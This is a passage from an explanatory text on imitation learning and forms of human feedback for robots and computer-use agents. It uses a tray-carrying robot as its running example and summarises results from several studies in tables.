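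Simchowitz and colleagues saw the same pattern on one of their difficult systems. Ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining random numbers in stages, did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But even random commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system settled by itself.

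Chunking is most useful when a robot already has a low-level controller that pulls its arm towards a commanded position, which keeps the arm stable. Chunking can't stabilize an unstable system, which needs constant correction. It also delays reactions to surprises. If a robot takes ten steps per second and executes them in chunks of eight, it can take up to 0.8 seconds to respond to a guest who walks into its path.

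For systems that aren't stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise while people record the demonstrations. The software slightly changes each command before the robot carries it out, but records the command the demonstrator intended. The robot keeps drifting off its usual path, so the recordings show how the demonstrator brings it back. The researchers prove that simple random noise of a fixed size is enough to keep the agent's errors from growing exponentially, provided the demonstrator can recover from small pushes. The demonstrator doesn't have to answer questions about the agent's behaviour later.

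On a simulated running robot, large enough noise did about as well as DAgger and DART, another method that repeatedly adjusts its data collection to the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more dependable than either. DAgger's early policies sometimes performed so badly that their runs were of little use.

Adding noise is less convenient with a human demonstrator. People react late, so the commands recorded just after a push don't yet correct for it. A team could use occasional larger pushes and leave those first moments out of the training data. It should also practise with empty cups.

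### Recoveries that nobody recorded

More skilled demonstrators provide less information about recovering from errors. If an operator keeps the tray robot within two centimetres of its path in every recording, the data contain nothing about what to do at ten centimetres. Collecting more recordings from the same operator mostly adds examples within the same two centimetres.

Data from a wider range of situations can solve the problem without changing the learning algorithm. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrator can steady the system and the recordings are spread out enough. Besides adding noise, a team can start some demonstrations in awkward situations, such as with the robot facing the wall or the tray already tilted, so that the recording shows the correction without showing anyone make the mistake.

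Demonstrating corrections from bad starting points works only for problems that someone thinks to set up. The team can place the robot at a bad angle but may not think of a guest's bag on the floor, and no demonstration can show the robot how to undo permanent damage, such as a broken cup. Watching the first policy fail is a good way to choose the starting points, and it requires far fewer answers from the demonstrator than DAgger, because the demonstrator only has to record the corrections.

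### Two good routes averaged into a bad one

Suppose a guest stands in the middle of the hallway. Half of the recorded operators steer the robot to the left, which we can write as −1, and half steer to the right, or +1. If training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action, the average loss for a prediction a is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

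The loss is smallest at a = 0, so the policy drives straight into the guest, which no operator ever did. More recordings make its prediction of a = 0 more precise.

The policy must be able to represent two separate options. If it chooses from a list of actions, the logarithmic loss leads it to assign 50% probability each to left and right and none to the middle. Diffusion policies can do the same for continuous actions, which is one reason they have become popular in robotics.

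Such a policy can still switch sides from one step to the next. If it picks a side at random at each of ten steps while the robot is near the middle of the hallway, it picks the same side every time only once in 512 attempts on average. Chunks of actions help because the robot keeps to one side for several steps. The policy could also take its recent movements into account, but it might then learn to repeat its last action.

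A team can avoid the problem by telling all its operators to pass on the left. This makes the demonstrations more consistent, so the team should need fewer of them. But the robot then has no example to follow when a chair blocks the left side.

A failure that looks like the result of averaging can have another cause. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy helped even when the demonstrator used only one method, because it also reduced compounding error. An improvement after switching to such a policy therefore doesn't show that the demonstrators disagreed. The team would have to check the recordings to see whether operators acted differently in the same situation.

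### The demonstrator's ceiling

If operators spill a cup in 5% of their runs, a policy that copies them perfectly also spills one in 5% of its runs. Even Foster and colleagues' favourable result bounds only the gap between the policy and the demonstrator, who may be far from the best.

A policy trained to copy people can do slightly better than they do when their mistakes are random. If nine operators out of ten slow down at the door and one forgets, a policy that always takes the most common action will slow down every time. But it can't remove a fault that most of the operators share, such as the pauses caused by a slow joystick.

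Teams can discard the worst recordings, but they may lose useful examples. Keeping only the fastest half of the tray runs should produce a faster robot. It may also remove most of the runs in which an operator corrected a mistake, since corrections take time. And no selection can produce a policy better than the best behaviour in the recordings.

To go further, the agent needs information about which results are good, such as a reward the team trusts enough to use for reinforcement learning after cloning.

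### Learning from the results of other actions

Agents that work through text or a computer's interface mostly choose from discrete options, so Foster and colleagues' analysis fits them better than the exponential result. They still go off course easily. Wang and colleagues, who collected the AgentNet recordings, ran one of their models 16 times on the same tasks with randomness in its choices switched off. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date. The model succeeded in 20.1% of single attempts but solved 38.6% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts, so a small change at the start was often enough to turn a success into a failure.

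Demonstrations can show a web agent how an operator books a flight, but not what happens after someone enters an invalid date. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the agent try several alternatives to the demonstrator's action in each situation. The software records what happens next, and no one has to score the results.

The researchers use these records in two ways. In world modelling, the language model first learns to predict the result of each action, such as an error message, and then trains on the demonstrations as usual. In self-reflection, the model sees the results of its own action and the demonstrator's, and explains why the demonstrator's action was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the demonstrator's action.

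They tested both methods with three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages of tasks completed. (SearchQA instead uses a score for how closely an answer matches the correct one.)

| Environment | Imitation only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
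| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation alone for every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. World modelling helped most in WebShop, where pages respond predictably. Self-reflection was especially helpful in TravelPlanner, where a plan has to satisfy several constraints.

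The methods also needed fewer demonstrations. They beat imitation on the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half on ALFWorld. When training continued with reinforcement learning in three of the environments, the models that had used either method kept their advantage over those that had only imitated.

Seeing the actual results of alternative actions seems to be important. The 8-billion-parameter model's success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it trained on explanations of the demonstrator's actions that it had written without trying any alternatives. The researchers suggest that these explanations may have contained invented facts.

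Saving human work this way requires the agent to take many more actions, and the records of those actions can be ten times as large as the set of demonstrations. The agent also has to be able to try wrong actions safely and then return to the same situation. This is practical on a copy of a shopping site but not on a live one, where a wrong click might place an order.

The agent also tries its alternatives only from situations that the demonstrator reached. It learns what an error message looks like, but it sees no example of how to recover from three mistakes in a row. Self-reflection, too, limits the agent to the demonstrator's level, because the model has to explain why the demonstrator's action was better even when its own was just as good. Zhang and colleagues found that self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives per situation, partly because larger sets sometimes included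 other actions that would have succeeded.

### Keeping recordings that contain mistakes

Earlier collections of computer-use recordings required every step of a demonstration to be correct. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because a model trained only on perfect runs has no chance to learn how to notice and correct errors.

To avoid teaching the agent the errors, they used a language model to compare the screenshots before and after each step. If a step was wrong or unnecessary, the language model explained why, and they left the step out of the actions the agent learned to predict. The step stayed in the history, so the agent could still learn from the correction that followed. In one example, the written reasoning at a later step identifies an earlier mistake in making a table and then fixes it.

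With this more detailed reasoning, a model trained on 17,000 recordings succeeded on 15.3% of tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, compared with 11.5% when the same recordings had shorter reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better self-correction. Both versions used recordings with mistakes, so the comparison shows the value of explaining errors but doesn't test whether keeping the flawed recordings helps. A direct test would compare the flawed recordings with an equal number of clean ones.

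The agents still had trouble recovering from mistakes. Doubling the step limit from 50 to 100 raised the success rate of a larger model in the project only from 34.1% to 34.8%. Many tasks needed fewer than 50 steps anyway, but the agents also wasted the extra steps by repeating themselves or failing to notice that something had gone wrong.

### How much of a long demonstration to use

Corrections often come late in a demonstration, so there is a reason to train on all of it. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested this with agents that complete tasks by typing commands. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,400 demonstrations, with each one cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes). They gave each trained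 agent eight attempts at every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

| Tokens kept | Training time (hours) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10.2 | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 21.7 | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| 12,000 | 35.4 | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| 16,000 | 50.8 | 110 | 26 | 9 |

Agents trained on the shortest extracts tended to stop too early. Longer extracts taught them to recover from failures. The number of successes that followed a visible failure rose from 61 to 82 as the cutoff increased from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, but rose by only one beyond that. Agents trained with the 16,000-token cutoff also took longer to finish the tasks they solved, which the researchers interpret as a habit of continuing unnecessarily.

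Dang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A short extract leaves out behaviour that the agent will need. But demonstrations become less alike as they go on, because each step depends on everything before it, so the later parts are harder to learn from the same number of recordings. This is consistent with the result from Foster and colleagues, which requires a candidate policy that matches the demonstrator exactly. A small model copying a stronger one may not be able to do that.

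The researchers got better results by training in two stages. They first trained on the opening 8,000 tokens of every demonstration, then on longer versions of only those whose continuations the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. Using three-quarters of the long continuations, up to 16,000 tokens, raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126 and the number of tasks solved at least six times from 9 to 14. Using half of them produced 122 successes and cut total training time by 23%.

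The rule for choosing continuations explains only part of the agent's success. When the researchers kept the least probable half instead, the agent still succeeded 120 times, a difference within the normal variation between tests. The rule made a clearer difference at 12,000 tokens, where the most probable half led to 121 successes and the least probable half to 112.

The demonstrations in this study came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and included only completed runs. People work less uniformly and take more detours, so the best cutoff for human recordings could be quite different. A team can find it by training an agent at each of two or three cutoffs and counting how often each one stops too soon or continues after the task is done.

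## Choosing another form of human input

A person can give a learning agent more than comparisons and demonstrations. The owner of the tray robot could score a run out of ten, click when a cup tips, take over with the joystick, explain her choice, or tell the robot to slow down at the door. Each of these inputs provides information that a plain comparison leaves out, but the learning algorithm needs a new assumption about how people behave to use it.

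### Every input as a choice

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, build on an account of human input that Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020. A person picks one option from a set, and is more likely to pick an option that leads to a higher return. If C is the set of options and R(c) is the return that option c leads to, the chance of picking c is

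$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(c)/\beta}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{R(c')/\beta}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model when the set contains two runs. For a demonstration, the set contains every run the person could have performed. For a takeover, it also includes doing nothing.

An algorithm can draw the wrong conclusion from sensible behaviour if it assumes the wrong set of options. Suppose an operator watches the tray robot approach the edge of a rug. The average return is 80 if she steers around the rug, 50 if she does nothing, because the robot may stumble, and 0 if she presses the stop button. With β = 10, she steers 95% of the time, so if she does nothing, the algorithm should raise its estimate of the return from crossing the rug. But if the joystick was unplugged and she had only the stop button, she would do nothing 99% of the time, and her inaction would be hardly any evidence about the rug.

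*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) cites Casper and colleagues, among others, for a trade-off between how informative an input is and how easy it is to give. A comparison takes one click and carries at most one bit. A demonstration of the tray task records 200 actions, but it takes skill and equipment. A choice among eight equally likely remarks needs only a keyboard and carries three bits, provided the algorithm can work out what each remark means.

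### Ratings

A rating is a score for a single run, for example from 1 to 10. Metz and colleagues fit a reward model to ratings by minimizing the squared difference between each clip's score and the sum of its predicted step rewards.

Ratings save viewing time. A rater who scores 100 runs watches each one once, and the scores rank all 4,950 possible pairs except ties. But ties can be common. If each point on the scale covers a range of 10 in return, runs with returns of 71 and 79 get the same rating, while a direct comparison might show which is better.

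Using scores adds the assumption that a 6 always means the same thing. An owner who gives the robot's first successful delivery an 8 may give a much better one a 6 a week later, because she now expects more. The reward model would then learn to score the better delivery lower. A team can check for this by mixing a few old runs into each rating session and seeing whether their scores change. The squared penalty also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which a rater may not intend.

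### Marks at moments the viewer picks

Some runs are too different to compare. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes this problem for an agent that follows spoken-style instructions in a simulated house. In each five-minute session, a person gave the agent tasks and questions they chose themselves, so no two sessions had the same conversation. Starting two sessions the same way would not have helped much, because they would soon have diverged.

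The team asked raters to watch one session and click whenever the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake. When a person asked the agent to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, raters marked picking it up as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake. They made about 14 marks per session. This takes less work than labeling every action, and the raters decide which moments matter.

The reward model gives each moment a score based on everything that has happened so far. A positive mark between two moments means the later one should score higher, and a negative mark means it should score lower. The agent's reward for a step is the change in score. As with the potentials in the hallway example, gains and losses cancel out, so the agent gains nothing from picking up the roll and dropping it again, as long as the score falls back to where it was.

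The agent first learned from recordings of people by behaviour cloning, then trained with both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning on the marks. On a test of placing one object next to another, this roughly doubled its success rate, which had stopped improving under behaviour cloning alone. When people gave it instructions live, it succeeded about 93% as often as human players did. The team did not test marks against comparisons, so the result shows only that adding marks works better than behaviour cloning alone.

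It also took 5.1 million marks from raters on 364,690 sessions, or up to 30,000 hours of recordings. The team trained the reward model on artificial mistakes too, which they made by attaching the wrong instruction to a session or swapping in an unrelated answer.

Marks are weak evidence about differences between complete runs because the reward model only compares two moments in the same run. Raters might give both a careful delivery and a hurried one a positive mark at the table. Unless they also mark the jolts on the way, the reward model is unlikely to score the careful delivery higher.

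### Corrections and takeovers

An operator who sees the tray robot heading for the rug can take the joystick, steer it around and hand control back. With DAgger, a person must supply the right action for every situation the agent reaches, whereas with takeovers they act only when something goes wrong. The Interactive Agents Team also used takeovers. A second person watched some sessions and took control when the agent was failing, which produced recordings of the agent's mistakes and how to correct them.

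Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tried to learn from the moment of the takeover as well as from the correction. They used 876 corrections from 120 people, who had supervised a robotic arm as it moved objects. Each correction produces many comparisons. The person presumably prefers the corrected path to the one the robot had planned, so the researchers compared the two paths at 30 matching points. They also assumed that the person's opinion of the robot fell at every step before the takeover, at step T:

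$$V(s_t) > V(s_{t+1}) \quad \text{for every } t < T$$

A takeover at step 60 thus yields 59 comparisons of neighbouring steps in addition to the 30 comparisons of paths. These comparisons overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than 89 separate answers would.

The researchers tested the learned values by inferring where the person wanted the object to go and by predicting how soon a takeover would come. In the tests they used to choose their models, comparing paths point by point gave an error of 0.07 in finding the goal, while comparing whole paths gave 0.70, on a measure where 0 is perfect. Using the steps before the takeover worked better for predicting its timing, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the point-by-point method. A model that used both did about as well on each test as the better of the two. Its results were similar for people whose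 corrections it had not seen.

The timing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score trained to fall until the takeover should predict takeovers well whether or not it measures what the person wants. Training the score this way also assumes that the robot's behavior gets steadily worse until the takeover, which is often false, since a robot can do well for 55 steps and then badly for five. However, a version that let the score rise to a peak before it fell did worse on both tests. Training also used the true goal positions, which a real project may not have. The researchers didn't train a robot on the learned values or test those values against ordinary comparisons.

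People also differ in when they take over. A nervous operator may grab the joystick at every quick movement, while a distracted one misses a spill, and an algorithm that treats silence as approval learns from both. A correction may also be only an emergency measure. An operator who brakes hard in front of a guest does not want the robot to brake hard in general, so treating the braking as better than the robot's plan is safer than copying it as ideal behaviour.

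### Stated reasons

A short reason can show which difference between two runs led to a choice. In the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, a language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a second network turns each run into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

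Suppose two numbers describe each run of a robot: the size of the cube it picks up and how red the cube is. The preferred run is (3, 5), the other is (1, 2), and the reason given is "the cube is larger", represented as (1, 0). The runs differ by 2 in size and 3 in redness, so an ordinary reward model could explain the choice by colour. The stricter of the two versions that Hwang and colleagues tested trains the model to explain the choice by size, and pushes it to score the two runs equally on what remains, which here is redness.

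The models were trained on two tasks, one in which the larger cube was always red and one in which it was always blue. When the colours were swapped, a model trained on plain comparisons judged 60% of pairs correctly in the picking task, while a model also given reasons for the comparisons judged 82% correctly. With camera images instead of exact positions, the figures for picking were 17% and 71%. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still resulted in 78% with exact positions. However, in a larger test with four tasks, the model with reasons did slightly worse on one of them, at 86% compared with 91%.

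Software supplied all the choices and reasons in these tests, and each reason named the feature that mattered. A person might say she chose a trajectory because "it was slower" when she actually liked it because no cup fell. The method would then direct the reward model towards speed, the misleading cue.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of runs by a simulated off-road vehicle and tick reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the reasons. They then trained a policy on an ordinary reward for reaching the goal plus the reward model's score, which they weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Three people judged the policies' runs without knowing which policy had produced them.

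The researchers also tested a penalty on large or rapidly changing step rewards, which requires no extra human input.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Chosen by judges, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen by judges, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
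| Comparisons, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Giving reasons helped more than plain comparisons did, but the penalty alone helped at least as much. Adding reasons to the penalty raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other, and made little difference to the judges' assessments. Nayak and colleagues don't report how many people gave the 350 answers, and three judges are too few to settle small differences. A team should still try the penalty before it pays people to give reasons. Reasons may be more useful when the training data contain a strong misleading cue, which this experiment did not deliberately create.

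### Comparisons along named axes

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move toast to a plate with a spatula. In one run it uses its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Raters may disagree about which run is better overall, but they can easily say which is more hygienic and which plates the toast better.

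Their method lets a person name the qualities and choose the better run on each:

1. A rater watches two complete runs side by side and gives a separate answer for each axis, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness.
2. A single reward model learns to score a run on any axis from the axis's name, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related.
3. The policy trains by behaviour cloning on all the runs, with each run's scores written into its instruction. It thereby learns what a fast run or an unhygienic run looks like.
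4. When the robot works, an operator asks for high scores on the axes that matter.

The team tested this on a real robot arm, making 20 attempts at each task with each method. The table compares it with behaviour cloning on the original demonstrations and with a version that used single overall comparisons and the same kind of policy.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Overall comparisons | Named axes |
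|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Move toast to a plate | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 33% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 34% | 75% |

The overall comparisons in the table come from a larger set of pairs, which gave roughly as many labels as the named axes had. Matching that number would have taken too long for the shorts, so the team collected fewer labels, but still spent more time on them than on the named axes. The advantage of named axes therefore doesn't come simply from having more labels. Part of it comes from the cube task, where a single overall score can't specify a bowl. The team designed this task to test whether an operator can redirect a finished policy. Without it, named axes still average 73%, compared with 39% for overall comparisons.

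In simulation, the method also taught a robot to combine qualities that never appeared together in a recording. The robot had fast examples of placing a nut on the left peg but only slow examples for the right one. It learned to place the nut on the right peg in about 253 steps, compared with roughly 390 for policies trained on overall comparisons. On a second simulated task, policies trained with named axes succeeded 84% of the time and those trained on overall comparisons 79%, a difference too small to show that either was better.

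For the toast, raters gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs, or five per pair, and used 41 different labels. The team found that each answer took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, because the rater watches the pair only once. At five answers, each pair would take about 2.7 times as long as an overall comparison, so a budget based on pairs has to allow for the extra time.

Torne and colleagues collected the labels themselves and don't report how many people gave them. They also fixed the axes in advance for three of the four real tasks, so only the toast task fully tested letting people name their own axes.

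Separate answers for each axis don't settle how to trade the axes off against each other. The owner of the tray robot can say that one run was faster and another was safer for the cups without deciding how much speed to give up to protect them. Whoever sets the scores when the robot is in use has to decide that. If they ask for both very high speed and very high care, the robot may not be able to produce such a run. Torne and colleagues list the choice of scores as an open problem.

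### Comparative language

With comparative language, a person watches one run and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". Yang and colleagues first train a model to represent runs and remarks as vectors in the same space, using pairs of runs that each come with a description of how the two differ. If φ is the vector for a run and ψ the vector for the remark, then φ + ψ represents a hypothetical improved run. They then train the reward model to score this hypothetical run above the original.

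The researchers also learn from what the person did not say. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the stove is probably the more important problem. The algorithm therefore scores the run with the requested change above imaginary runs with other changes. This follows the account of human input as a choice, where the options are the remarks the person could have made.

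Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comparisons and 20 typed remarks, in separate sessions, and rated the robot's best run after every five. In the final survey, scores were on average 23.9% higher with remarks than with comparisons. Remarks also took 11.3% less time, including typing. People watched one run per remark instead of the two needed for a comparison, but thinking and typing used up much of the time they saved on viewing.

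| Satisfied with | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 people | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

People also rated the robot higher with language over the whole session, although their ratings fell between the fifth and tenth remarks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the drop could be due to chance in such a small group, or that people were more lenient at first.

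These results don't account for the preparation. Before anyone could give a useful remark, the team had to record 321 runs and assemble 496 sentences, many written by a language model. The robot also chose its best run from only 32 recordings and did not train a new policy. In two simulated settings, the model matched remarks to the right direction of change 83% to 85% of the time. The model also can't be relied on for objects that were missing from the preparatory data.

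A remark such as "slower at the door" gives the direction of a change but not its size, and the owner doesn't want the robot to slow to a halt. When Yang and colleagues used each remark only to pick the next run, without a reward model, the simulated robot sometimes cycled among good but imperfect runs because the method didn't retain earlier remarks. A reward model retains information from all the remarks, but finding the right speed still takes later ones such as "a little faster".

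### Six inputs side by side

Metz and colleagues compared ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive comparisons in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. A description is a value assigned to a group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive comparison is a judgement of which of two such groups is better. For each type of input, they generated 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on them, and then used that model to train a policy.

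No type of input was best in every environment. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally led to the best policies, but demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Other inputs matched or beat plain comparisons across the environments. With added errors, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. A moderate number of errors sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections, perhaps because the errors made the model rely less on nearly identical pairs.

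All these findings come from simulated feedback. Software with access to the true reward grouped the situations and gave each group its average reward. A person can't easily put a number on a cluster of joint angles and speeds, so the input that worked best is also the hardest to collect from people. Corrections came from expert policies, and the team kept only those that improved the return, whereas real operators also make corrections that don't help.

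The comparison also used the same number of examples for every type of input, regardless of how long each would take to collect. If a rating takes 5 seconds and a demonstration takes 3 minutes including the reset, 10,000 ratings take about 14 hours and 10,000 demonstrations take 500. The results therefore don't show how a team should spend 100 hours of human time, but they are a good reason not to assume that comparisons are best.

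### Combining inputs

Different inputs can make up for one another's gaps. In the account of input as choice, an algorithm combines them by looking for a reward under which all the recorded choices are likely:

$$\log P(\text{all inputs} \mid R) = \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid C_i, R)$$

The difficulty is deciding how reliable each input is. If the algorithm assumes that operators steer almost perfectly, a habit such as pausing at the door can outweigh hundreds of comparisons in which people preferred not to pause.

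Metz and colleagues tried a simpler combination. They trained a separate reward model for each of their six inputs and averaged the predictions, either equally or with more weight on the less uncertain predictions. On one running robot, the average did as well as the best single input. On a walking robot, it did no better than a typical single input, and sometimes worse. Adding another input can therefore make the combined reward model worse than a good single one.

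The most common order is demonstrations first and judgements after. Ibarz and colleagues used these two phases on Atari games in 2018. Demonstrations give the agent basic competence, so raters don't spend time comparing two robots stuck against a wall. Judgements can then help it outperform the demonstrators. The Interactive Agents Team followed the same order but used marks instead of comparisons, and kept some behaviour cloning throughout.

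Demonstrations can also provide comparisons without further human work. Metz and colleagues paired each demonstration with a run of random behaviour and labelled the demonstration as better. This worked better than using moderately good runs in place of the random ones. But a demonstration is easy to tell from random behaviour for many reasons. A demonstration of carrying a tray differs from random movement in smoothness, direction and use of the door, and the owner may care about only one of these.

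In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, corrections and a robot's own attempts in a method called RECAP. According to Torne and colleagues, the method learns to predict a robot's prospects from whether attempts succeeded and how much time remained. It then labels each action by whether it improved those prospects, and the policy learns to act according to the label. The policy can therefore also learn what to avoid from poor attempts.

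The version that Torne and colleagues built for comparison shows how this finds good and bad steps without step labels. Each step subtracts 1 point, and a failed run subtracts another 100. If the tray robot is sure to arrive in 50 steps, its prospects are −50. A normal step raises them to −49. A wrong turn that leaves it 60 steps away lowers them to −60, so the turn gets a score of −10. These scores depend on predicting the prospects accurately, which requires enough successes and failures to learn from.

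On the simulated task of putting two objects away in the right order without dropping them, this simplified version of RECAP succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 84% for named axes. The recordings for that task contained few complete successes, which makes learning difficult for a method based on outcomes. The result doesn't show how well the full version of RECAP works, but it fits the earlier finding that an agent that rarely succeeds learns little from success labels.

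### Automatic checks of outcomes

A program can sometimes determine whether a run succeeded, for example by checking whether a file has the right contents, whether software passes its tests, or whether a simulated object is in the right box. Once someone has written the check, applying it to another 10,000 runs takes almost no extra work, so it suits reinforcement learning with many attempts.

A check tests only for what its writer thought of. In the table-setting task, for example, policies that learned from success or failure put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. Adding the successful attempts to the demonstrations raised average success on the four real tasks only from 31% to 37%.

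An easily checked version of a task may also differ from the task itself. The Interactive Agents Team trained some agents on programmed rewards for instructions such as putting one named object next to another. These agents did well on the programmed tests but struggled when people spoke to them freely. A request to put a cup down "near" someone can be worded and carried out in many acceptable ways, and no simple distance rule covers them all.

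A program can't directly check the results of other tasks, such as whether advice was wise, whether a room looks tidy or whether guests felt safe as the robot passed. A team can ask a language model to judge them, but the judges in AgentHorizon often missed unrequested side effects, so the team has to measure a judge's errors before relying on it.

Many tasks can be partly checked automatically. Sensors could confirm that the tray arrived with every cup on it, and people could then compare only the runs that passed. They would judge how the robot moved rather than whether it succeeded. The final reward must also include the check, because the reward model's training data will contain no failed runs.

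### Matching the input to the task

The choice depends on what people can do and see, and on which mistake the team can best tolerate. It is worth testing two forms of input with the same number of human hours each, because the same number of labels can take very different amounts of work.

| Behaviour and agent | Input to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Computer task with a result that a program can inspect | Demonstrations, then automatic checks | The agent causes side effects that the check ignores |
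| Robot that people can steer, with mistakes they can undo | Demonstrations, then takeovers | The algorithm treats an operator's silence as approval |
| Robot that people can judge but not steer, such as the backflipping one | Comparisons of clips with the same start | The reward model relies on a misleading cue |
| Long robot task with several qualities, such as speed and care | Comparisons along named axes | Nobody decides how to trade one quality against another |
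| Open-ended sessions that are too different to compare | Marks at chosen moments | The marks don't rank complete runs by quality |
| Many single runs that have to share one scale | Ratings | Raters' standards drift |
| Task in which the aim and a misleading cue usually occur together | Comparisons with reasons for some of them | People give a reason that did not drive their choice |
| Adjusting a working robot to one person's taste | Comparative language | A remark gives a direction but no stopping point |
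| Advice with effects that appear later | Judgements after real or simulated consequences | The simulator consistently favours bad advice |
| Limit on a rate, such as one spill in 50 runs | A stated number, measured over many runs | Too few runs to detect rare accidents |
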